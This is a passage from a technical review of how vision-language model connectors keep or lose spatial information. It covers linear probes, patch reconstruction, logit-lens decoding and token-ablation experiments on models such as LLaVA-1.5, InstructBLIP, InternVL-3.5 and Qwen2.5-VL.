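Song and colleagues also reran ViCrop on LLaVA, where it slightly lowered TextVQA accuracy, from 57.21% to 56.67%. Zhang and colleagues had reported a gain of more than seven points, but the difference between the two results is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues withheld the text extracted from the images by a separate reading program, and their baseline accuracy was almost ten points lower, so the two teams probably gave the model different inputs. Song and colleagues also list ViCrop's layers as 14 for InstructBLIP and 17 for LLaVA, while Zhang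 and colleagues report 15 and 14. The rerun is a reason to doubt that the gains carry over to other setups, but it isn't a clean replication. In the same tests, ViCrop raised TextVQA accuracy for LLaVA-NeXT, from 72.03% to 73.49%, and for Qwen2.5-VL, from 85.70% to 86.89%.

Song and colleagues ran these attention measurements and accuracy tests on LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL, which have no resampler. Composing a map for a model like InstructBLIP also requires choosing a connector layer, and their tests don't cover that choice.

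### Have recent models returned to learned queries?

Two model families have moved away from resamplers with learned queries. Qwen-VL's successors use patch merging. *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes MiniCPM-V 4.6 as merging 2 by 2 blocks twice, once inside the vision encoder and once after it. A 448 by 448 image still becomes 64 tokens, as in version 4.5, but they now form an 8 by 8 grid in which each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. The lookup formula for merged tokens therefore works for version 4.6 but not for version 4.5.

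Researchers still develop learned-query connectors, as *MS-Resampler* shows, and one prominent model has brought them back in a new form. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) describes a document-reading model whose encoder is itself a small language model. Its input is a list of image vectors, each covering a 64 by 64 pixel area, followed by an equal number of learned queries. The image vectors can all attend to one another, while each query can attend to every image vector and to the queries before it. Only the queries' outputs go to the language model that writes the text. The purpose is to let the encoder put a page's content into a sensible reading order, where other models read it row by row. On a benchmark of document pages, the model scored 91.09 overall, against 87.36 for its predecessor, and errors in reading order fell from 0.085 to 0.057.

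Unlike ordinary resamplers, this design makes it easy to mistake the query tokens for a grid of image positions. A view of the whole page produces 256 query tokens, which fit a 16 by 16 grid, and each of up to six crops produces 144, which fit a 12 by 12 grid. The matching image vectors do form those grids, but the query tokens need not. If the reordering works as intended, token 100 holds whatever the model reads around the hundredth step. To draw a map, an analyst has to trace attention through the whole encoder, including where one query passes information to the next, because a single layer's weights would miss much of it.

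## What probes and reconstruction find in the tokens

The token-to-patch matrix estimates which patches each visual token got its information from, but it doesn't show what information the token contains after the connector. To find out, researchers train probes to predict an object's location from the tokens, train networks to reconstruct the original patch vectors, or translate the tokens into words. The results matter most for resamplers, where the order of the tokens doesn't indicate location.

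### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a single layer that a researcher trains on vectors from a finished model while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top} t + b),$$

where *t* is the vector under study, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The probe can only weight the numbers in *t* and add them up. If it predicts the property well on new images, the vector contains the property in an easily readable form.

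A good probe score doesn't show that the language model uses the property. A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Researchers can try a deeper probe, but a powerful one may compute the property from raw clues in the vector, so its score would reflect the probe as much as the vector.

What a probe tests also depends on its input. A probe that gets one token at a time tests whether each token encodes its own place, while one that gets all the tokens at once tests the weaker requirement that the whole set encodes where something is.

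### Locating objects from Q-Former tokens

In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) probed the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP by concatenating all of an image's query tokens and training one linear layer on the result. The Q-Former also took the text of each task as input, so its output already combined the image with the phrase in question.

On RefCOCOg, the probe had to predict the box around an object from a phrase describing it. This benchmark is usually scored by the share of predicted boxes that overlap the human-drawn box by at least half. On VSR, the probe judged whether a caption about the spatial relation between two objects was true. The team designed the easiest task, Region Cell Matching (RCM). They divided each image into a 3 by 3 grid, paired a description of an object with the name of a cell, such as "top left", and had the probe judge whether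 the two matched. Half the pairs were false, so guessing scores 50%.

The table gives test scores in percent. ViLT is a model of similar size that works on patch tokens and has no resampler.

| Model | RefCOCOg | VSR | RCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, frozen | 30.26 | 64.97 | 69.49 |
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, trained with the probe | 71.72 | 80.50 | 81.35 |
| InstructBLIP Q-Former, frozen | 19.92 | 55.72 | 63.08 |
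| InstructBLIP Q-Former, trained with the probe | 69.34 | 76.99 | 80.86 |
| ViLT | 68.93 | 71.53 | 83.25 |
| People | – | 95.40 | 92.29 |

Training the Q-Former along with the probe added 41 points for BLIP-2 and 49 for InstructBLIP on RefCOCOg. The gains were smaller on the two yes-or-no tasks, at 16 and 21 points on VSR and 12 and 18 on RCM. Pantazopoulos and colleagues conclude that the pretrained resampler's output largely lacks spatial information, but that 32 tokens are enough to hold it if training encourages this. They attribute the lack to pretraining objectives that match whole images with whole captions and don't require the model to locate objects.

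The frozen tokens contain some information about location. BLIP-2 scores 69.49% on RCM, about what a classifier would score by identifying the right answer 39% of the time and guessing at random otherwise. However, the RefCOCOg scores may overstate what the tokens contain, because a probe that always predicts a large box in the middle of the image would sometimes be right, and Pantazopoulos and colleagues report no such baseline.

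Deeper probes helped only a little. Four-layer probes raised BLIP-2's RefCOCOg score from 30.26% to 34.49% and InstructBLIP's from 19.92% to 34.49%. The identical figures may be a copying error. If correct, they are less than half of what the trained Q-Formers reached. Probing earlier layers of the Q-Former gave no gain, so the final layers didn't discard spatial information that earlier ones held.

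The frozen Q-Formers did best on large, central objects. For BLIP-2, a category's RefCOCOg score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the size of its objects and −0.51 with their distance from the image centre. Large objects are easier for any model, because an error of a few pixels matters less for a large box. But the correlation with size fell to 0.45 when the Q-Former was trainable, which suggests that the frozen tokens have their own bias toward large objects. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think that the Q-Former summarizes the most central things in the image. These correlations come from averages over a few object categories, and some have p-values above 0.05.

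Another caveat is that the BLIP-2 Q-Former came from the first stage of pretraining, before any training with a language model. The InstructBLIP Q-Former, which had been trained to provide input to a language model, scored lower on all three tasks. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that a strong language model keeps the training error low even when the Q-Former passes on little detail, so the Q-Former loses some of the information it had encoded.

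They studied only resamplers that combine image and text themselves. They excluded Flamingo-style models, which combine the two in later layers of the language model, and Qwen-VL, which places the visual tokens next to the text. They also didn't test whether larger models do better. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about the Perceiver resampler in Idefics2, although the low RefCOCO score that Yao and colleagues found for their own Q-Former is consistent with them.

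The full InstructBLIP model, including its language model, answered 61% of VSR questions and 51% of RCM questions correctly. Its RCM score was no better than guessing, even though a linear probe on the same Q-Former reached 63%. The Q-Former therefore encoded some information about location that the language model didn't turn into correct answers. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute this failure to InstructBLIP not having been trained on similar tasks.

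### Position in models that keep the grid

Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual tokens from LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 to predict each token's row and column. They did this at each layer of the vision encoder and the language model, and at the connector's output, using 50,000 ImageNet images for training and 10,000 for testing.

In both vision encoders, the classifiers could read position from the early layers, but the signal had largely vanished by the last ones. At the connector's output, it was strong mainly for the four corner tokens. It then rose quickly inside the language model and peaked around layer 12 in the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, layer 13 in the 13B version and layer 7 in InternVL-3.5. (One of the paper's captions swaps the two LLaVA layers.)

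The language model gets much of this spatial information from the order of the tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that it uses the corners and the ends of rows as anchors to rebuild the two-dimensional layout from a one-dimensional list. When they shuffled all the visual tokens, the 7B model's accuracy at locating objects fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. Since LLaVA-1.5's grid is always 24 tokens wide, a token's place in the sequence fixes its row and column, so a probe can recover both by detecting only that place. High probe accuracy in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the visual features themselves regained positional information.

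The loss of position information in the encoder doesn't harm a heat map on a model like LLaVA-1.5, because the token order still gives each token's position. With a resampler, any location information in a query token has to come from the patch vectors. Most resamplers take those vectors from late encoder layers, where position was hardest to read in the two models that Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied.

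This may partly explain why the frozen Q-Formers did so badly, but it can't be the whole reason. The trainable Q-Formers located about 70% of the described objects, apparently with no change to the vision encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained enough information to find them. The study's encoders also differ from those in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, and may keep more of the position signal.

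### Neighbours before and after the connector

Li and colleagues, in *Lost in Embeddings*, tested how much connectors change the information they receive. Their first measure compares an image's nearest neighbours, meaning the *k* images with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector:

$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}.$$

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 67%. The overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and for Idefics2, which uses a Perceiver resampler, and about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL, which merges patches in blocks of four.

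A low overlap shows that the connector rearranged the images, but not that it lost information. To check whether the rearrangement did harm, Li and colleagues searched a collection of photographs of 200 bird species for images similar to each query photograph. The table gives the average overlap on this collection and the percentage of queries for which at least one of the five nearest images showed the same species.

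| Model | Neighbour overlap | Before the connector | After the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.82 | 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.81 | 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.74 | 26.44 |

After the connector, search got worse in LLaVA and Idefics2 but more than twice as good in Qwen2.5-VL, probably because Qwen2.5-VL's neighbours were poor to begin with. If a gull photograph's neighbours were other kinds of birds on similar water before the connector and other gulls afterwards, the overlap would be zero even though search had improved. Li and colleagues suspect that this comes from training. LLaVA's encoder stays fixed while the connector learns to pass on its features, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's encoder continued to train with the rest of the model, so its vectors before the connector did not have to summarize the image well by themselves.

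Neighbour overlap has little bearing on spatial maps. Li and colleagues averaged each image's vectors into one before comparing images, and the average does not depend on where in the picture each vector came from. A connector could therefore score 100% even if it scrambled every location.

### Rebuilding the patches

Their other test does depend on location. Li and colleagues trained a separate network *f* to predict the original patch vectors from the connector's output, and recorded the error at each patch:

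$$L_j = \lVert v_j - f(t_1, \dots, t_n)_j \rVert^2,$$

where *v* is a patch vector and the *t* vectors are the visual tokens. For a resampler, a low error everywhere requires tokens that encode both what was in the image and where. The network gets 64 tokens from Idefics2 in no spatial order and has to put the right content back at each of 576 positions.

The table gives the average error on COCO photographs and the CIDEr score, which measures how well the model's captions match human ones. The last column is the correlation between an image's error and its caption score, which should be negative if images that the connector damages more get worse captions.

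| Model | Patch vectors | Visual tokens | Error | CIDEr | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 0.087 | 81.28 | −0.077 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.796 | 53.64 | −0.214 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 1.069 | 13.04 | 0.001 |

Idefics2 fits the expected pattern best. Its captions scored 66.13 on the quarter of images with the lowest error and 40.84 on the quarter with the highest. The correlation is weak but statistically significant for LLaVA and absent for Qwen2.5-VL.

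Qwen2.5-VL's error is suspicious because it is 1.069 on all five image collections that Li and colleagues tested, and because it is higher than Idefics2's even though the merger compresses its input less than Idefics2's resampler does (by a factor of 1.4 against 2.5). Li and colleagues scaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation. If the reported error is an average over the entries of the scaled vectors, as its label "MSE" (mean squared error) suggests, a network that ignored the tokens and always returned the average vector would score about 1. The reconstruction network for Qwen2.5-VL may therefore have learned almost nothing. If so, differences in error between images would show how unusual their patches were, not what the merger lost, and we would have no reason to expect them to track captioning.

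The captions are also a problem. A CIDEr score of 13 is very low, and Li and colleagues note that this model is particularly sensitive to prompt wording. If most of its captions scored badly because of their style, the score could reflect little about the image.

The design of the reconstruction network also affects the comparison between models. LLaVA's network was small and processed each token separately, while the other two models needed a transformer to handle the change in the number of tokens. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA with the same connector, the error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate loss in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network. Idefics2's error of 0.796 is therefore an upper bound on the loss. Its tokens may hold a good deal of information that the network failed to extract,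 which would fit with how well Idefics2 answers questions from 64 tokens.

### A map of what can't be recovered

Plotting the error at each patch gives a spatial map that requires no token attributions or token-to-patch matrix. It has one value for every patch, even when the connector is a resampler. The map is the same for every question because the connectors in these three models don't take the text as input, whereas a composed map changes with the output it is meant to explain.

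Li and colleagues checked these maps on photographs that blind people had taken and asked questions about, where annotators had outlined the region containing the answer. In LLaVA, higher error inside that region was associated with lower accuracy, while higher error outside it was associated with slightly higher accuracy. In Idefics2, higher error anywhere was associated with lower accuracy. They found no clear relationship for Qwen2.5-VL. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered "18". The patches over the fifth number, an 8, were among the ten with the highest error in the image.

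The pattern for LLaVA is what we would expect from a useful map of lost detail, but the maps have two weaknesses. A low error doesn't prove that the tokens stored the patch, because a network trained on many photographs can fill in a patch of sky from the sky around it. The paper's coloured overlays show the difference in length between the original and rebuilt vectors, which can be zero even when the vectors point in different directions, so the yellow squares marking the ten worst patches are a better guide.

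The error map is most useful alongside a composed map. If an answer appears to depend on a road sign but the patches over the sign have a high error, the query tokens may have attended to the sign without retaining its text. The composed map would look the same whether or not they had retained the text.

### Translating tokens into words

An analyst can use the logit lens to see which word a visual token most resembles, without training anything. Neo and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5 on 170 COCO photographs, each with an object of 20,000 to 30,000 pixels. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens had the correct class name as their top word. The best layer was on average about layer 26 of 33.

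For Qwen2-VL-2B, Neo and colleagues report that 6.5% of "the visual tokens" matched the correct class, on 253 photographs. This figure is comparable with LLaVA's only if both have the same denominator, and the wording is ambiguous. A typical COCO photograph has 640 by 480 pixels, so an object of that size covers about 6.5% to 10% of it. If the 6.5% refers to all the image's tokens, at least two thirds of the object's tokens decoded correctly, far more than in LLaVA. If it refers only to the object's tokens, the rate is less than a third of LLaVA's. Neo and colleagues say they followed the same method for both models, which favours the second reading.

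Choosing the best layer for each image raises both figures because the choice requires knowing the right answer. Neo and colleagues don't report how often the class name appeared on tokens outside the object, so the 23.7% is weak evidence of how sharp a map of the object would be. However, requiring the exact class name as the top word is strict, since some of LLaVA's tokens decoded to something more specific, such as the pattern on a sweater.

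A word at a given position doesn't always come from the patch at that position. In a photograph of several apples, numbers that may have been the apple count appeared on background tokens. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens with an average vector, the numbers still appeared and the model's description didn't change. They suspect the numbers are an artifact of the language model's processing. A heat map for the number would highlight a part of the background that had no role in the count.

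The method can also miss objects when it is applied at a single layer. In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens on a hat and a bowl decoded correctly from the earliest layers, but tokens on a plate had no informative top word until the middle layers. *LatentLens* (2026) compares visual tokens with the internal vectors of text and finds readable descriptions at every layer, including layers where the logit lens gives word fragments and punctuation. In one example, a token that the comparison matched to "couch" decoded to "potato" under the logit lens. These are selected examples, but they show that a token can carry information even when its top word is uninformative. As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, even a correct word shows only that the information is present at that layer, not that the model uses it.

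### Training tokens to keep their patch's meaning

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to keep a visual token tied to its patch, because the loss applies only to the words the model writes. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, add a loss on the visual tokens themselves. For an object word *w*, such as "cat", it is

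$$L = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} \log p_i(w) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log\big(1 - p_i(w)\big),$$

where *O* is the set of tokens that overlap the object's box, *B* is the set of all other visual tokens, and *p* is the probability that the logit lens gives the word at token *i* in the last layer. The loss falls when tokens inside the box decode to "cat" and tokens outside it don't. They add half of this loss to the usual one when fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

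They scored the maps by thresholding them and measuring how well the bright area overlapped the outline of a described object. On RefCOCO, LLaVA-1.5 scored 59.4% before fine-tuning, 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.8% with the extra loss. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.2%, 65.1% and 71.2% in the same three conditions. Some improvement was expected, since the loss trains the model to produce these maps.

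The results on other tasks are better evidence that the tokens changed in a useful way. The fine-tuned models were asked for the coordinates of an object's centre in new images, with object categories that weren't in the training data. LLaVA-1.5's median error was 13.0 pixels after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.2 pixels with the extra loss, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 7.0 to 6.3. Accuracy on two general question-answering benchmarks hardly changed. The loss uses bounding boxes, though, so a token on the carpet in the corner of a cat's box is also trained to decode to "cat".

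High-norm tokens cause another problem with logit-lens maps. The lens takes the dot product of a token's vector with the output weights for a word, so a token ten times as long as another at the same angle to those weights gets ten times the raw score. In a second paper, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, show that such tokens can dominate the maps for Qwen2.5-VL. They use the cosine of the angle instead, which ignores length:

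$$R_i(w) = \frac{U_w \cdot h_i}{\lVert U_w \rVert \, \lVert h_i \rVert}.$$

Here *h* is the token's last-layer vector and *U* holds the output weights. Without training, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 63.2% to 66.2% on RefCOCO and from 28.8% to 36.9% on a collection of ImageNet photographs. Part of the gain may come from the smoothing it applies to its maps, since smoothing also improved overlap scores in the tests of Token Activation Map. After training with a loss based on the same angle, the ImageNet score rose to 57.4%. The gain was nearly as large for object categories with no counterpart in the training data as for the rest.

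To check that the maps identify tokens the model needs, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki replaced the highest-scoring tokens with an average vector. Accuracy on described objects fell from 91.8% to 77.4%, compared with 87.6% when they replaced the same number of random tokens. Random tokens mostly miss the object, so they are a weak baseline, and the test doesn't show that the angle picks out better tokens than the ordinary logit lens.

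Neither loss transfers directly to a resampler, because both require knowing which tokens lie on the object, and a resampler's query tokens have no position in the image. A version for resamplers would have to train location into the tokens some other way, which is close to what happened when Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained the Q-Former and the probe together.

### Drawing on a region without encoding where it is

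A composed map can correctly show a location that the tokens don't contain. Suppose one of an image's four patches contains a ball with value 5 and the other three are background with value 1. A query gives a weight of 0.7 to the patch with the ball and 0.1 to each of the others. The query token is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 whether the ball is in patch 1 or patch 4. When the ball moves from patch 1 to patch 4, the query's row in the token-to-patch matrix changes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), so the composed map follows the ball. But the language model receives 3.8 both times, so it can't tell the images apart.

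This case is extreme, because real patch vectors contain some information about position. But the map always has an advantage over the language model, because the analyst has the resampler's attention weights and the language model receives only the tokens.

InstructBLIP seems to be a case of this. Choosing crops with Zhang and colleagues' composed maps raised its accuracy on TextVQA by about 12 points. But in the RCM test, the same kind of model did no better than chance at identifying which ninth of the image contained an object. The two results come from different images and tasks, but they are compatible if the queries gather information from the right region without encoding its location.

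A composed map can therefore be correct even when the probe score is poor, but a hot spot on the left of the map doesn't show that the model could report that the object was on the left.

Probing the whole set of queries doesn't show whether each query encodes the place it drew from. An analyst could test this by computing the centre of each query's row in the matrix and training a probe to predict that point from the query token alone. Pantazopoulos and colleagues didn't run this test. If a query favours the same region in every image, the probe could score well just by learning which region goes with which query. Comparing it with a control probe given only the query's number would show how much the token itself adds.

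## What happens when an object's tokens are removed

Token ablation can show which visual tokens the language model uses, while probes can't. An analyst blanks the tokens over an object and asks the model about the object again. If each token still represents the part of the image at its grid position, the model should no longer recognize that object but should still recognize the rest of the image. If the vision encoder had spread the object's features across the grid, blanking a few tokens at its location would have little effect.

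The usual replacement is a mean embedding:

$$e'_k = (1 - m_k)\,e_k + m_k\,\bar{e},$$

where *m* is 1 for each chosen token and 0 for the others, *e* is a visual token as it enters the language model and *ē* is the average visual token over many unrelated images. Neo and colleagues, who ran the test on LLaVA-1.5 in 2024, averaged over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They wanted a replacement with the norm of a real visual token, because visual tokens typically have much larger norms than word vectors. The match is only rough, since an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than a typical one of them. A control that replaces the same number of random tokens shows whether the replacement itself does damage.

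### Small objects in LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues chose simple COCO photographs with fewer than four annotated objects and a small target that appears only once. A model can guess an object from its surroundings, so they also covered the target with noise and kept only photographs in which the model then stopped reporting it. They tested the model by having it describe the image, answer "Is there a [object] in this image?", and, for a hand-picked set of photographs, answer open questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

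| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and one-token border | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two-token border | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| High-norm tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Top tokens by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

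Removing the tokens for the object and its border hurt performance far more than removing 40 random tokens, so most of the information the model needs is near the object's position. Removing the high-norm tokens had little effect, so LLaVA-1.5 doesn't seem to depend on them to recognize a small object.

The LLaVA-1.5 results seem to come from only 39 photographs, although the filtered set had 4,318. Outside the random-token row, every percentage in the description and yes-or-no columns corresponds to a whole number of images out of 39 (33.3% is 13 of 39, and 71.8% is 28 of 39). The results for LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a different language model, seem more reliable because its yes-or-no figures are consistent with a sample of 488 photographs. Replacing the object's tokens and a one-token border around them changed 86.5% of its yes-or-no answers, compared with 28.5% for the object's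 tokens alone, 26.6% for 40 tokens chosen by integrated gradients, and none for 40 random tokens.

### What the border implies for sharp outlines

Removing a one-token border along with the object adds about 21 tokens to the object's 13 and more than doubles the damage in LLaVA-1.5. The encoder may have mixed some of the object's features into neighbouring patches. The border also contains context that could help the model recognize what is left. Removing the border while keeping the object would help separate these explanations, but Neo and colleagues didn't try it.

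A heat map that stops exactly at an object's outline leaves out tokens the model uses. In LLaVA-1.5, one token covers a square about 27 pixels wide in a 640 by 480 photograph padded to a square, so a halo of that width around an object may be correct. Scores that measure overlap with a human-drawn outline would count the halo as an error.

Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from the answer position to the object and its border in every layer. The model kept 67% of its performance on the open questions, whereas replacing the same tokens had left it with only 13% of its correct answers. Much of the object's information must therefore reach the answer through other positions, such as the words of the question, which had already attended to the object. A map of attention from the answer position alone shows only the last step of this process.

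### Boxes and names on a larger filtered set

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 with a stricter dataset and a harder task. They started from COCO validation photographs, corrected annotation errors, and dropped objects that covered less than 0.4% or more than 60% of the image. Each remaining object was the only one of its category in the photograph.

As a control, each object was erased from its photograph, and LaMa, an inpainting program, filled the gap with plausible background. An object passed for a model only if the model identified it in the original and missed it in the filled version. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 passed for all three models, in 1,720 photographs. This filter gives a clean test of visual evidence, but it excludes objects that a model could guess from their surroundings, so removing an object's tokens may impair identification less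 on ordinary photographs.

The models had two tasks. For localization, they gave the coordinates of a box around a named object, and the score is the average success rate at three overlap thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). For classification, they listed the objects in the image. The table gives accuracy in percent. In LLaVA-7B, the object, integrated gradients and random control conditions each replaced 8% of the tokens. In InternVL-3.5, the object condition replaced 10 to 13% in the model's two views, while the other two conditions replaced 16%.

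| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B, localization | LLaVA-7B, classification | InternVL-3.5, localization | InternVL-3.5, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 | 58.10 | 72.64 | 83.30 |
| Object | 5.92 | 19.44 | 11.27 | 33.19 |
| Object and one-token border | 0.73 | 11.25 | 3.77 | 23.71 |
| Top tokens by integrated gradients | 15.84 | 43.95 | 16.21 | 71.00 |
| Random tokens | 35.09 | 56.58 | 70.46 | 83.02 |
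| High-norm tokens | 35.07 | 59.48 | 72.64 | 83.41 |

Both models lost most of their ability to localize the object, while random replacements of similar size lowered their scores by at most 2.2 points. The InternVL-3.5 result shows that tokens keep their position through pixel shuffle and tiling as well as through a one-to-one projection. The 13B version of LLaVA fell from 46.98% to 7.37%. The pattern was the same on Pascal VOC, a second photograph collection, where InternVL-3.5 fell from 85.78% to 26.35%.

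Classification held up better. InternVL-3.5 still named a third of the objects whose tokens were removed, and about a fifth when a two-token border around them was removed too. Some of this is probably guessing from context. The three models named an erased object in 27 to 45% of the inpainted photographs when asked the same list question.

When the mask was shrunk by one token, so that it removed an object's interior but left its rim, LLaVA-7B lost only 3.6 points of localization and 2.8 of classification, and InternVL-3.5 lost 0.3 and 1.5. These losses are small partly because an object two tokens wide has no interior, so the shrunken mask removes nothing. For larger objects, the remaining rim seems to hold enough information to identify the object and draw the box. A map with a dark interior and a bright rim could therefore be faithful even though it looks wrong.

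### Removing the thumbnail's tokens or the tiles' tokens

InternVL-3.5 represents each object in two views, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues also replaced the object's tokens in one view at a time. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| View in which the object's tokens were replaced | Localization | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Thumbnail | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 46.1 | 16.1 |
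| Both views at once | 61.4 | 50.1 |

The thumbnail matters much more for localization than the tiles, although it has fewer tokens. With the study's limit of six tiles, a 640 by 480 photograph gets a 3 by 2 grid. An average object covers about 36 of the 256 thumbnail tokens and roughly 170 of the 1,536 tile tokens.

Removing an object's tokens from both the thumbnail and the tiles lowers classification accuracy three times as much as the two separate removals combined, so each view can largely replace the other when the model only has to name the object. An ablation map that replaces one token at a time would therefore give a low value to a spot the model needs, because the other view still covers it. To get one value for a spot, an analyst should replace its thumbnail token and tile tokens together.

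The results are also evidence against giving the two maps a fixed weight. Removing the thumbnail tokens reduced localization 3.8 times as much as removing the tile tokens, but reduced classification only 1.4 times as much. The balance also depends on object size. For small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels), localization fell by 64.8% without the thumbnail tokens and 54.3% without the tile tokens. For large objects (over 96 by 96 pixels), it fell by 26.1% without the thumbnail tokens and could rise by 6.5% without the tile tokens. Dropping the tile map may therefore be harmless for large objects but misleading for small ones.

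The figures for small objects probably come from few examples. The filter removed objects covering less than 0.4% of the image, which is 1,229 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph. "Small" means under 1,024 pixels, so only photographs with fewer than 256,000 pixels could contribute small objects.

### Shuffled and enlarged objects

Removing tokens shows that the object's information is at its location, but not that the model reads the location from the grid. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested whether it does by copying randomly chosen object tokens into the ring around the object. This enlarged the object without keeping its structure, so an eye might appear below a mouth. The predicted boxes grew with the object. With one added ring, they best matched the true box expanded by one token, and with two rings, the true box expanded by two. A token's position in the grid therefore determines the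 location the model reports.

In another test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside the object's mask. LLaVA-7B's localization stayed at 35.30%, and the 13B version's fell by 1.8 points. They conclude that the tokens together mark the object's extent and that their arrangement inside it hardly matters.

That conclusion doesn't fit InternVL-3.5 well. The paper describes the drop in localization as slight, but the reported accuracy falls by about half, from 72.64% to 37.70%. This may be because the shuffle moved tokens between the tiles and the thumbnail, which have different scales, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did. So far, the container account is well supported only in LLaVA-1.5.

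Detail inside an object on a LLaVA-1.5 map therefore deserves little trust when the output is a box. The model gives nearly the same box wherever the cat's ear sits within the cat, so a hot spot on the ear is weak evidence of how the model found the cat's edges. Naming an object depends even less on position. Shuffling every visual token left LLaVA-7B's classification accuracy at 62.42%, slightly above the baseline, and lowered InternVL-3.5's by only 2.1 points. A map for the word "cat" can show which tokens supplied the evidence, but the model would have output "cat" with those tokens in other places.

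### Integrated gradients against object masks

Both teams ranked tokens by integrated gradients and found that removing the highest-ranked ones usually did less damage than removing the object's tokens. The attribution method may still be sound, because the highest-scoring tokens can be a poor set to remove even when the scores divide credit fairly.

Suppose ten tokens cover a dog, and any one of them is enough for the model to answer "dog". Dividing the credit evenly gives each a score of 0.1. If a background token scores 0.15, the top five are that token and four dog tokens. Removing those five leaves six dog tokens, so the model still answers "dog". The answer changes only when all ten dog tokens are removed. An object mask has an advantage here because the person who drew it knew which tokens belong together.

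The comparison reverses when only a few tokens are replaced. In InternVL-3.5, replacing the top 4% of tokens ranked by integrated gradients lowered localization by 29.0 points, while replacing the tokens in the shrunken object mask, 4 to 5% of the total, lowered it by only 0.3. In LLaVA-7B, the losses were 13.2 and 3.6 points. The top-ranked tokens mattered much more than those in the object's interior.

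The gap between the two removal methods also depends on the task and dataset. On Pascal VOC, InternVL-3.5's localization score was nearly the same after gradient-based removal (27.00%) and object removal (26.35%). Its classification score was much lower after object removal (52.94%) than after gradient-based removal (89.34%).

The comparisons support using integrated gradients to find tokens that matter, since the tokens it selected beat randomly chosen ones by a wide margin. A low score doesn't prove that a token was irrelevant, however, because redundant tokens share credit. The comparisons also don't test whether the whole ranking is accurate, which would require removing tokens in many different groups.

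### Qwen2.5-VL and questions about spatial relations

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) extended the test to Qwen2.5-VL and its merged grid, using 614 photos from What's Up, a benchmark of household objects in controlled arrangements. For each photo, the model located a target object and a reference object, and chose the relation between them, such as "left of" or "behind", from four options. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy in percent.

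| Tokens replaced | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.53 | 86.64 | 96.11 |
| Target | 19.60 | 86.32 | 94.79 |
| Target and one-token border | 2.55 | 84.69 | 89.74 |
| Reference | 84.31 | 25.57 | 95.77 |
| Reference and one-token border | 83.28 | 4.34 | 92.83 |
| Random, as many as target and border | 83.29 | 85.71 | 94.51 |

Replacing one object's tokens ruined the bounding box for that object but barely changed the other object's box. This is the clearest evidence that a token's position in the merged grid still corresponds to a location in the image, because the other object serves as a control within the same photograph.

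Answers about relations barely changed, so Liu and colleagues concluded that spatial reasoning needs coarse grounding but not precise boxes. The evidence comes mainly from Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-7B scored 24.82% on relations before any ablation, about chance for four options, so removing tokens could hardly have lowered its score.

Guessing may also explain part of the result. If the reference is on the right side of the photograph, the model can guess that the target is on the left without seeing it. Liu and colleagues removed the target's tokens or the reference's tokens, but their table has no row for removing both. Performance on both tasks fell most when they blocked attention to object tokens in every layer, so the model does use those tokens for relations. A low ablation score for the target in a "left of" question may therefore mean only that the model could answer from the reference.

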